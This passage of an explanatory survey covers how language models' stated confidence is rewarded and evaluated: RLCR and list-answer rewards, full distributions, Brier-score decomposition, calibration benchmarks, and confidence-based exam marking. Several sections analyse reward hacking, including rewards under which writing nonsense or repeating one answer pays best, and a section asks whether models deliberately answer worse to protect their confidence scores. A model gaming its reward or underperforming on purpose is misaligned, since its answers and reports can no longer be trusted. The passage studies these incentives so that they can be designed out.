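With $K=3$, honest entries for A, B and C are worth 0.52, 0.23 and 0.07, and nonsense is worth 0. Without the reward for right answers, the same entries would be worth −0.08, −0.07 and −0.03, so nonsense would again be worth the most.

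Multiplying the value of an entry by $K$ gives $Kp - p(1-p)$, which is the honest-report value under a correctness reward of $K$. A correctness reward of 1 was already enough for the Brier score, so lists of two or more answers have more than they need. The difference is largest on hard questions. Raising an answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.036 to the expected reward with $K=3$, compared with 0.0075 under RLCR. But errors in confidence are penalized less. Being off by 0.3 on one of three answers lowers the expected reward by 0.03 instead of 0.09.

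The answers must be distinct because each correct one adds to the reward. If a model could list A three times, its expected reward would be 1.56, compared with 0.82 for listing A, B and C. Puri and colleagues therefore give no reward to a list that repeats an answer.

### Lists compared with single answers

Starting from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, Puri and colleagues ran experiments with lists of three answers on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients whose symptoms fit several diagnoses. HotpotQA-Modified has one right answer per question, but the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, which are then tested.

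The table compares models trained with RLCR on single answers and on lists. Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score are calculated for one answer, which is the first answer when the model gives a list. To measure coverage and length, the researchers sampled the single-answer model three times.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Coverage | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
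| DDXPlus | Single answer | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | List | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 510 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | Single answer | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | List | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 622 |
| MBPP | Single answer | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 518 |
| MBPP | List | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 251 |

(The paper defines coverage as the share of answers that are right, but a share can't reach the 1.38 that lists score on MBPP, so the MBPP values must be the number of right answers per set.)

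Coverage rose on all three datasets, and writing three answers took less than half as many tokens. The effect on the first answer was mixed. On DDXPlus, list training lowered accuracy by 12 points, from 0.55 to 0.43, but the drop is not visible in the ECE or the Brier score. A calibrated model with accuracy $p$ has a Brier score close to $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.25 at both accuracies.

Accuracy also fell, from 0.50 to 0.42, when the researchers trained the model to list answers and rewarded only correctness, so the confidences didn't cause this loss. A likelier cause is that the reward counts right answers anywhere in the list, so the model gains nothing by putting the best one first.

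On MBPP the list model was better than the single-answer model on every measure, but it doesn't seem to have been less confident. Its ECE was lower because more of its programs worked. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which would be 0.80 for the single-answer model and 0.85 for the list model.

Three distinct programs may still share one idea, because Puri and colleagues count programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In one of their examples, from a model trained on correctness alone, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate values they store. Since the tests accept any program that works, a model can get nearly the full reward by writing small variations on one solution.

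### Confidences that add up to 1 out of habit

List training made calibration worse on only one dataset, HotpotQA-Modified. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so calibrated confidences would have totaled less than 0.3 on average. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, as if the right answer had to be on the list.

The tendency can't have held on every question. The ECE for the totals was 0.44 and 27% of the lists were right, so the totals averaged at most about 0.71, which is still far too high.

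The reward did favor lower confidences. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, and the model states 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Stating the actual probabilities instead would raise its expected reward by 0.06. The training rules also penalized only totals above 1. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. If the confidences in nearly all the sampled lists add up to 1, the model has few better lists to learn from. Puri and colleagues say that exploration could in principle have stopped the model from making its confidences add up to 1, but that in practice it didn't.

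So a total of 1 can itself be a sign of overconfidence when the right answer may be missing from the list.

### Training on written distributions

Wang and colleagues trained models to write full distributions. On open-ended questions, these include a "None of the above" entry, to which the model can assign the remaining probability. They took the entry with the highest probability as the model's answer and applied the RLCR reward to it. A reply whose probabilities didn't sum to 1 got a reward of −1.

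Puri and colleagues describe this as concurrent work that extends RLCR to distributions. But the reward still scores only one answer and one confidence. A model that reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C has an expected reward of 0.36, and so does one that reports 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. The other probabilities affect the reward only because the total must be 1 and none of them may exceed the top one.

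The distributions still gave better confidences for the top answer. Wang and colleagues trained three models in each of three formats: one confidence, two guesses with a confidence each, and a distribution. The table shows the Brier score of the chosen answer, averaged over three multiple-choice datasets or two open-ended ones.

| Starting model | Questions | One confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
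|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.302 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Open-ended | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice | 0.340 | 0.283 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open-ended | 0.289 | 0.213 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Multiple-choice | 0.296 | 0.240 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Open-ended | 0.271 | 0.202 | 0.181 |

In each row, the three accuracies were within two percentage points of each other, so the lower Brier scores don't come from choosing worse answers. But on MedQA, a medical exam dataset that the researchers also used for training, the Llama model scored worse with a distribution (0.235) than with one confidence (0.221). Its gains on multiple-choice questions came from the other two datasets.

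Wang and colleagues argue that writing a distribution makes a model reason about the alternatives. Their tests without training suggest that much of the benefit comes from requiring the confidences to total 1. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.426 with one confidence and 0.392 with two guesses. When it rated all the options, it scored 0.393 without the requirement and 0.247 with it. The score was lower still, at 0.199, when the researchers instead took the unrestricted ratings and divided them by their total.

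Dividing by the total lowers inflated confidences, which helps most on questions the model usually gets wrong. It can also make the confidences less informative. On open-ended questions, a right answer from Qwen3-4B had higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time when the model normalized its own numbers, and 64% of the time when the researchers normalized them.

Training also improved the rest of the distribution, although the reward never scored it. The summed Brier score of Qwen3-4B's full distributions fell from 0.387 to 0.347 on MedQA and from 1.190 to 1.124 on MedXpertQA, a harder medical test. On MedXpertQA, the trained model still did worse than if it had given every option equal probability, which scores below 1 for any number of options.

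Mathematics suits distributions less well, because a worked solution usually leads to one answer, with no obvious alternatives. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution instead of one confidence lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% before training. After training, accuracy was 74.0% with a distribution and 73.7% with one confidence, with Brier scores of 0.201 and 0.225 respectively.

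### Scoring every option by sampling one

When the options are known, a developer can train all the probabilities at once. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) did this in *SanSi* with a model that writes no text. It receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each. The usual way to train it is to apply proper scoring rules to the whole distribution. They also tried a reward based on one option at a time. The model samples an option from its own distribution and receives 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it reported for that option.

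This resembles the answer-and-confidence format, but it trains the full distribution. Let $r_a$ be the reported probability of option $a$, and let $y_a$ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The training method adjusts the model in the direction that makes a sampled option more likely, in proportion to its reward. That direction is the gradient of $\ln r_a$, written $\nabla \ln r_a$. Since the model samples option $a$ with probability $r_a$, the average adjustment is

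$$\sum_a r_a\,(y_a-r_a)\,\nabla \ln r_a = \sum_a (y_a-r_a)\,\nabla r_a = -\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (r_a-y_a)^2.$$

The last expression is half the negative gradient of the full Brier score. The first step works because $\nabla \ln r_a$ equals $\nabla r_a / r_a$. The model rarely samples an unlikely option, but dividing by $r_a$ makes the adjustment larger when it does. Chen, Kash and colleagues used the same correction for a firm that chooses its actions at random.

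If the model reports 0.8 for A and the true probability is 0.6, the average reward for sampling A is −0.2, and training makes the model less likely to sample A. If it reports 0.4, the average reward is 0.2, and training makes it more likely to sample A. When the reported probabilities match the true ones, every option has an average reward of 0 and the adjustments cancel out.

However, the reward is not itself a proper score. In the three-candidate example, an honest report earns 0 on average, while reporting 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 earns 0.03. The method still works because it treats the subtracted probability as a constant when it updates the model. Ranking trained models by this reward would favor underconfident ones.

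Gan and colleagues trained the model with ordinary scoring for 200 steps and then with the sampled reward for the remaining 800. On 10,027 test questions from 59 sources, its accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 72.0% for a model trained with ordinary scoring throughout, a difference small enough to be chance. Its ECE was lower, at 0.076 compared with 0.093. But when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, the model trained on the sampled reward gave a firm answer more often, 21.6% of the time compared with 17.5%.

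The lower ECE may not be due to sampling, because ordinary scoring used the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores, whereas the sampled reward follows the Brier score alone. Training with only the logarithmic score gave an ECE of 0.104, so the Brier score seems to help calibration with or without sampling.

A developer who has an answer key has little reason to sample answers from the model's distribution. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which gives the same derivation, notes that scoring the distribution directly leads to the same optimum without the noise of random samples. Sampling is useful when the developer learns only how the chosen option turned out, as when an office forwards a letter to one department.

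The derivation also requires the model to choose each option with exactly the probability it reports for that option. This holds automatically when the model samples its answer from the probabilities it reports. But a model that writes "home win, 0.7" might give that answer in nine replies out of ten, so subtracting the written 0.7 from its reward would not reproduce the gradient of the full Brier score.

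## Evaluations of models that rate their own answers

The scores used to train a model can also be used to compare models, but in the answer-and-confidence format, two models that give different answers are forecasting different events.

Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.1, while another is right 50% of the time and always gives 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the less accurate model has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.25. The RLCR reward ranks the more accurate model higher, at 0.25 against 0.01.

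### Three parts of a Brier score

A standard way to see what went wrong is to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, $q_k$ their stated confidence, $a_k$ their accuracy, and $a$ the accuracy over all groups. The mean Brier score is then

$$\sum_k w_k(q_k-a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

The first part, reliability, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher resolution improves the score. The third, uncertainty, is the score the model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time.

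The earlier model stated 0.9 on 60 questions and got 45 right, then stated 0.5 on 40 questions and got 20 right. Its reliability is 0.0135, its resolution 0.015 and its uncertainty 0.2275, which gives a Brier score of 0.226. Nearly all of that score comes from the model's 65% accuracy rather than the quality of its confidences.

For rain forecasts, the uncertainty part of the score depends only on how often it rains, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days and doesn't affect comparisons between them. For a model that picks its own answers, the uncertainty part depends on the model's accuracy. It peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time and falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. Among models that are right less than half the time, a more accurate model therefore has a larger uncertainty part, which makes its score worse before the other parts are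 counted.

Subtracting $a(1-a)$ from each model's score removes most of this effect but not all, because resolution, the improvement in score from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, cannot exceed $a(1-a)$. That limit is 0.0475 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.25 for a model that is right half the time.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a result close to the 10% case. A model solved 9 of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, or 10.3%, but its stated probabilities of success averaged 0.617. Its Brier score was 0.351. Splitting that score using the published results for five confidence bands gives a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. According to the paper, stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. Stating 0.103 every time would have scored 0.093, better than the best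 model in the benchmark described next, even though the model would still have failed on about nine in ten conjectures.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions written for the test and kept private. A quarter of the questions involve spatial reasoning, a quarter involve precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last quarter ask for facts that are meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asks for one letter and a probability from 0 to 100 that it is correct. Every model answered every question three times.

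The benchmark's baseline is a model that picks an option at random and states 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The table shows some of the results, and its last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Uncertainty, $a(1-a)$ | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.724 |
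| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.649 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.600 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| Random guessing | 0.250 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

The paper concludes that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially", mainly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, doesn't have the best Brier score. But its score equals that of the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimals. Across all 15 models, the rankings by Brier score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.91. The decomposition predicts this because every model was right more than half the time, and in that range higher accuracy improves the score.

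The uncertainty column gives a different picture of who knew which answers were right. The human volunteer scored 0.103 better than someone who stated 70.5% every time, a bigger margin than any model's. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest with 0.079, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview managed 0.040. (The volunteer was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so this says little about people in general.)

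Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cause is overconfidence, since its stated confidence had little relation to its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time and scored better than it would have by stating that figure for every answer, yet its Brier score was still only 0.191 (lower is better). Random guessing gets a good Brier score because it is usually wrong and its stated confidence is low, so scoring worse than it is not by itself a sign of poor calibration. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would score 0.24.

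The treatment of refusals has a similar problem. The benchmark replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse hard questions. But this replacement has an expected score of 0.1875, and an honest answer with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 has a higher, and therefore worse, expected score. A model that is 50% sure would expect 0.25 if it answered and 0.1875 if it refused. Most actual refusals were unrelated to this incentive and came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to quote copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions.

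On the unknowable questions, the models tended to give a confidence of 25% but were right much more often. The prompt defines 25 as guessing at random, which may explain why they gave that number so often.

### Calibration error on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, about three quarters of which are not multiple choice. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and also reports a calibration error from 0 to 100. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it corresponds to the reliability part of the Brier score and leaves out resolution and uncertainty.

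After the site's September 2026 update, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Squaring those two errors as fractions gives reliability penalties of 0.04 and 0.26. Because the two accuracies are so close, this is good evidence that the second entry's confidences are much better calibrated than the third's.

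Calibration error is harder to compare between models with very different accuracy, because it can fall by half as accuracy rises even if stated confidence stays the same. The lowest entry was right 2.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 89. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 97 at that accuracy and 45 at the top entry's accuracy.

The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models got it wrong. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will tend to be overconfident on questions picked because models get them wrong, especially if it was one of the models used for screening.

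Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and tested seven models on both versions of the exam. Calibration errors on the whole exam fell by 7 to 10 points but remained between 32 and 63. On the corrected items alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

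Newer models are also overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. The number of wrong answers given with high confidence depended on how the researchers graded the answers, but it was substantial under every grading method they tried.

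In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. Their confidence ratings had little resolution, since their accuracy barely rose with stated confidence. Their accuracy did rise with human experts' ratings of how feasible each prediction was, so those ratings helped identify the more predictable questions.

### Scoring the decisions that confidence supports

Calibration is not all that matters to someone who relies on an answer only above some level of confidence. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) score confidence by the decisions it leads to. Their behavioral alignment score (BAS) averages the points gained or lost by hypothetical users who each accept an answer only if the stated confidence reaches their own threshold. Every threshold has equal weight.

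This is the Brier-log hybrid that Tan and colleagues tested as a reward, with $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Its honest-report value,

$$p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

rises with $p$. The model that is right 10% of the time and says so scores 0.005, and the one that is right half the time scores 0.153. BAS therefore ranks these two models correctly without a separate correctness reward.

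A model that always states a confidence of 0 scores 0, since nobody accepts its answers. A negative score means that these imagined users would, on average, do better to ignore the model. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested 12 models. All 12 scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with scores from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. They all scored above zero on the multiple-choice medical questions of MedQA.

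BAS can distinguish models that have similar ECE. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19% and 20%) and ECE (68% and 69%), but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama reported near-certainty on more of its wrong answers.

BAS's sensitivity to confidence near 1 can also be a weakness. A wrong answer scores −3.6 at 0.99 confidence and −5.9 at 0.999, although few users would treat the two differently. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to AI agents, notes that a single failure can dominate the score if the model was nearly certain of success. The average then depends heavily on how close to 1 the model happens to put its confidence.

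Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues removed most of the penalty by adjusting the confidences afterward. They used held-out questions to map each stated confidence to a more accurate one, which raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.024. But Llama would have scored about 0.020 if it had stated its overall accuracy, 19.4%, as its confidence in every answer. Phi-4 reached 0.004, which it also would have scored with a constant confidence. After the adjustment, the models' confidences no longer misled users, but they still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

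### What calibration means for a chosen answer

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call the usual notion of calibration "confidence calibration" and argue that it is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it doesn't account for which answer the model gave.

In their example, a model diagnoses two equally common kinds of patient. It tells the first kind that they have disease 1, with confidence 0.6, and is right 20% of the time. It tells the second kind that they have disease 2, also with confidence 0.6, and is always right. Over all patients, the model is right 60% of the time, so its confidence calibration is perfect. Yet its confidence is off by 0.4 for every patient, too high for the first kind and too low for the second. Someone told "disease 1, 0.6" wants to know how often people given that diagnosis have the disease, which is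 20% of the time.

Top-label calibration requires that, among all cases in which the model gives the same answer with the same confidence, the share of correct answers equals that confidence. In the example, the ordinary ECE is 0 and the top-label ECE is 0.4. The top-label ECE is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, because errors in opposite directions for different answers can cancel only in the ordinary version.

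Gupta and Ramdas tested an image classifier with ten categories. When its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, its overall accuracy matched its average confidence almost exactly. But in that range, it was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one category and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. Across four classifiers, the top-label calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy separately for each predicted category, was often two to three times the ordinary calibration error.

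Top-label calibration is easy to check for soccer results, because one can collect the matches for which a model predicted a draw with confidence 0.4 and see whether about 40% of them were draws. This check is rarely possible for open-ended questions, because most answers come up only once. A model that always writes the same nonsense with confidence 0 would also pass it, because its answers are always wrong.

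A stricter kind of calibration applies to full distributions. Among all matches forecast at 0.7 for a home win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.1 for an away win, 70% must be home wins, 20% draws and 10% away wins. A forecaster who gets the 0.7 right but swaps the other two numbers passes the top-label test but fails this one. This test is hard to run because it needs enough cases for each distribution. A model that rounds to the nearest tenth has 11 possible confidences for one answer, but 66 possible distributions over three candidates and 1,001 over five. Gupta and Ramdas consider this kind of calibration infeasible to verify with even four or five candidates. A common compromise is to check each candidate separately, for example by counting how often matches end in a draw when the model gives a draw 0.2.

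### An evaluation of full distributions

The Brier score of a full distribution avoids the problem of different events and doesn't require grouping similar forecasts. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) used it to audit typed decision models. Like the model that Gan and colleagues trained, these return a probability for every listed option without writing text. They compared Jev 1.13, available only as an online service, with five versions of Laya, whose weights are public.

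The task was to identify the intent behind a user's short request from five options, one of them correct. Brom and Weigang used 2,000 requests in Portuguese and 2,000 in English, half for adjusting the models and half for the reported scores. Assigning equal probability to all five options would give a Brier score of 0.8.

| Model, Portuguese requests | Accuracy | Brier score, full distribution | ECE |
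|---|---|---|---|
| Laya multilingual, as released | 0.731 | 0.370 | 0.045 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.947 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| Laya multilingual, trained on this task | 0.973 | 0.045 | 0.012 |

(The calibration figures for Laya are from after a standard adjustment. Jev's are for its probabilities as returned.)

All the models faced the same five events on each request, so their Brier scores are directly comparable, but the scores still depend on the options the evaluator chose. When Brom and Weigang used wrong intents that were more similar to the right one, Jev's accuracy in Portuguese fell by 4.2 percentage points.

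Even here, "confidence" can mean different things. Laya reports the highest probability as its answer confidence, while Jev rescales that probability so that an even spread counts as 0. With five options, a top probability of 0.6 becomes a Jev confidence of 0.5. Scoring Jev's confidence as if it were the probability of being correct would make it look underconfident. The audit avoids this by using the highest probability throughout. (What it calls top-label calibration is the confidence calibration of Gupta and Ramdas.)

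Calibration also varied widely between topics. The released multilingual Laya had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Some of that gap arises because ECE tends to be too high in small groups.

Software often uses the model's probability to decide whether to act alone or ask a person. Brom and Weigang tested thresholds meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the decisions the software makes alone. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on a sample failed too often in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method with a statistical safety margin did not fail too often in any of them. But the margin is valid only for data like the sample. With a threshold chosen on English requests, Jev reached the target of 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

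### Both formats on the same questions

Comparing formats within one model avoids some of these problems if the format doesn't change the answers much. Wang and colleagues made this comparison before training any models, changing only the prompt. The table gives the Brier score of the chosen answer, averaged over the datasets from their training experiments. The last column shows what the model would have scored by stating its overall accuracy every time.

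| Model | Questions | One confidence | Two guesses | Distribution | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Multiple-choice | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open-ended | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.304 | 0.246 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple-choice | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open-ended | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple-choice | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 | 0.223 |
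| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-ended | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.243 |

Accuracy varied by at most 2.5 percentage points within a row, so the differences in score come almost entirely from the confidences. Every model scored worse with a single confidence than a constant confidence would have, but five of the six scores with a distribution beat the constant.

The advantage persisted when Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 replies per question on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and combined them. Weighting each answer by its single stated confidence did worse than counting how often the answer came up. Distributions matched the strongest alternative's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation.

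Asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy on the mathematics problems of OlympiadBench and worsened its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298. The lower accuracy by itself raises the uncertainty part of the score from 0.195 to 0.221, so a little under half of the total increase comes from worse answers and the rest from worse confidences. Stated confidence on mathematics is generally poor. *Probability is Not Enough* found mean calibration errors between 32% and 40% for the confidences that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote.

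Asking a model for several candidate answers can capture part of the benefit. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked five models for three candidate answers with probabilities and scored the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. On SimpleQA, BAS improved for all five models, rising from −2.97 to −0.25 for Llama 3.3 and from −0.66 to −0.22 for GPT-oss-120B, while accuracy hardly changed. All five scores remained below zero, so the average user would have done better to ignore these models.

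The same model can also give different answers in different formats. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares several sources of confidence on the same 1,000 questions per language. One source uses the option with the highest internal probability, another uses the most frequent answer in ten samples, and a third uses the answer the model writes next to a percentage. If these answers differ, the scores don't measure confidence in the same answer. Having every method rate one fixed answer would solve this, but the model would no longer be rating an answer it had just chosen, and that difference can itself change its confidence.

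### Whether tested models play the score

A model that was never trained on a confidence score has no evident reason to answer badly to improve that score, and the ConfidenceBench prompt doesn't mention the Brier score. Honest effort in such a test is therefore little evidence of what the same model would do after training with that score as its reward.

One can check whether asking for a confidence makes a model's answers worse by also running it with a prompt that asks only for an answer. Wang and colleagues did this for their four models on both kinds of question, which gives eight comparisons. Adding a request for one confidence lowered accuracy in one comparison, by 1.8 percentage points for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, and raised it slightly in the other seven, so these models weren't giving bad answers to protect their scores. For a model trained on a confidence score, the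 check would also need its accuracy from before training, because it might have learned to give bad answers whether or not the prompt asks for a confidence.

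## Studies of choosing an answer and then rating it

Students taking an exam usually know the marking scheme, so unlike an untrained model, they have a reason to adjust their stated confidence to get a better mark. Exams have also scored confidence for much longer than language model studies have. Echternacht (1971), in *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests*, traced the practice to about 40 years earlier. Some exams ask for a probability for every option, and others ask students to choose an answer and then say how sure they are.

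### Spreading probability over the options

On a five-option question, a student who rules out three options but guesses wrong gets the same zero as a student who knew nothing. The statistician Bruno de Finetti wanted exams to measure the difference. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (Leclercq and Poumay, 2004) quotes his 1965 claim that "partial knowledge exists" and that detecting it is "necessary and feasible".

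Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, describe two of de Finetti's methods. In one, students assign a probability to every option and are graded with a proper scoring rule. For example, a student asked which of five words is closest in meaning to "whelp" might give 0.6 to "puppy", 0.4 to "duck" and 0 to the other three.

In the other method, students only rank the options. With three options, they give 3 to the most likely and 1 to the least likely, and their score is the number they gave the correct option. If a student believes that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the honest ranking has an expected score of 2.5. Putting B first and A second lowers it to 2.2. This method needs no special scoring formula, but the ranking doesn't show whether a student is 60% or 90% sure of A.

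De Finetti also suggested giving young children five gold stars to divide among the options. Each star stands for a probability of 0.2, so the same student can't report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly. The closest reports are three stars for A with one each for B and C, or three for A and two for B. Either raises the expected Brier score by only 0.02.

Poizner and colleagues tested the first two methods on 507 psychology students at the University of Oklahoma. The questions covered obscure topics, such as how to identify a Kentucky rifle. Fact sheets let each student rule out one to four of the five options, so the researchers knew how much each student could know. A third of the students gave probabilities, a third ranked the options and a third only chose an answer. Both of de Finetti's methods measured the students' knowledge more reliably than right-or-wrong marking, and a further experiment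 with an ordinary vocabulary test gave the same result.

This is probably because these methods remove much of the luck. The probability group's score was one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability on the right option, with a floor for very low probabilities. A student who had narrowed each question to two options could put 0.5 on each option and score 0.70 on every question. Under right-or-wrong marking, the same student would have to guess on each of the eight scored questions, and would get four right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A student with three options left would average 2.7, so luck would often place that student above the first.

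Students first had to learn the method from four pages of instructions. The instructions were long, but 32 students who tried them out correctly answered 7.59 of 8 questions about the method on average. Poizner and colleagues warned that some examinees might never learn to use probabilities well, and that these examinees' errors could cancel the gain in reliability.

### Certainty-based marking

Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a simpler scheme, which began at University College London in 1994. Students choose an answer and then one of three confidence levels. Depending on the level, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. The learning platform Moodle offers the same marks and explains them to students in *Using certainty-based marking*.

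An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns an average of $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p-2$ marks at level 2 and $3p - 6(1-p) = 9p-6$ marks at level 3. The table gives some examples.

| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ | Nonsense ($p=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $p$ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | $4p-2$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | $9p-6$ | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −6 |

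Levels 1 and 2 have the same expected mark when $p = 4p-2$, which gives $p=\tfrac23$. Levels 2 and 3 have the same expected mark when $4p-2 = 9p-6$, which gives $p=0.8$. A student should therefore choose level 1 when $p$ is below $\tfrac23$, level 2 when it is between $\tfrac23$ and 0.8, and level 3 when it is above 0.8.

A right answer earns 1, 4 or 9 marks more than a wrong one at the same level, so the scheme meets the condition for a best-answer incentive. At every level, an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected mark, so a model never gains by deliberately answering wrongly. In the example with candidates A, B and C, the best expected marks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and nonsense gets 0.

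The marks also fit the earlier formula for guessing penalties, in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points at threshold $t$. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 or loses 4, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.8. Level 1 itself corresponds to a threshold of zero, since a wrong answer there loses no marks.

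Small changes to the marks can make the scheme fail. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* describes a version used elsewhere with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 marks. Level $k$ then has an expected mark of $k(2p-1)$, so level 3 is best whenever $p$ is above one half, leaving the question blank is best below that, and levels 1 and 2 are never worth choosing. This version still rewards choosing the most likely answer but not reporting confidence honestly, which is the opposite of the Brier score alone.

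A more complicated scheme, by Hassmén and Hunt, does work. It has five levels, which give 20, 54, 74, 94 or 100 marks for a right answer and 10, −8, −32, −64 or −120 for a wrong one. The switching points are about 0.35, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90. Even at the lowest level, a right answer earns more than a wrong one, so a student gains nothing by failing on purpose. Gardner-Medwin objects that students can't remember the marks.

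### Reliability and calibration in exams

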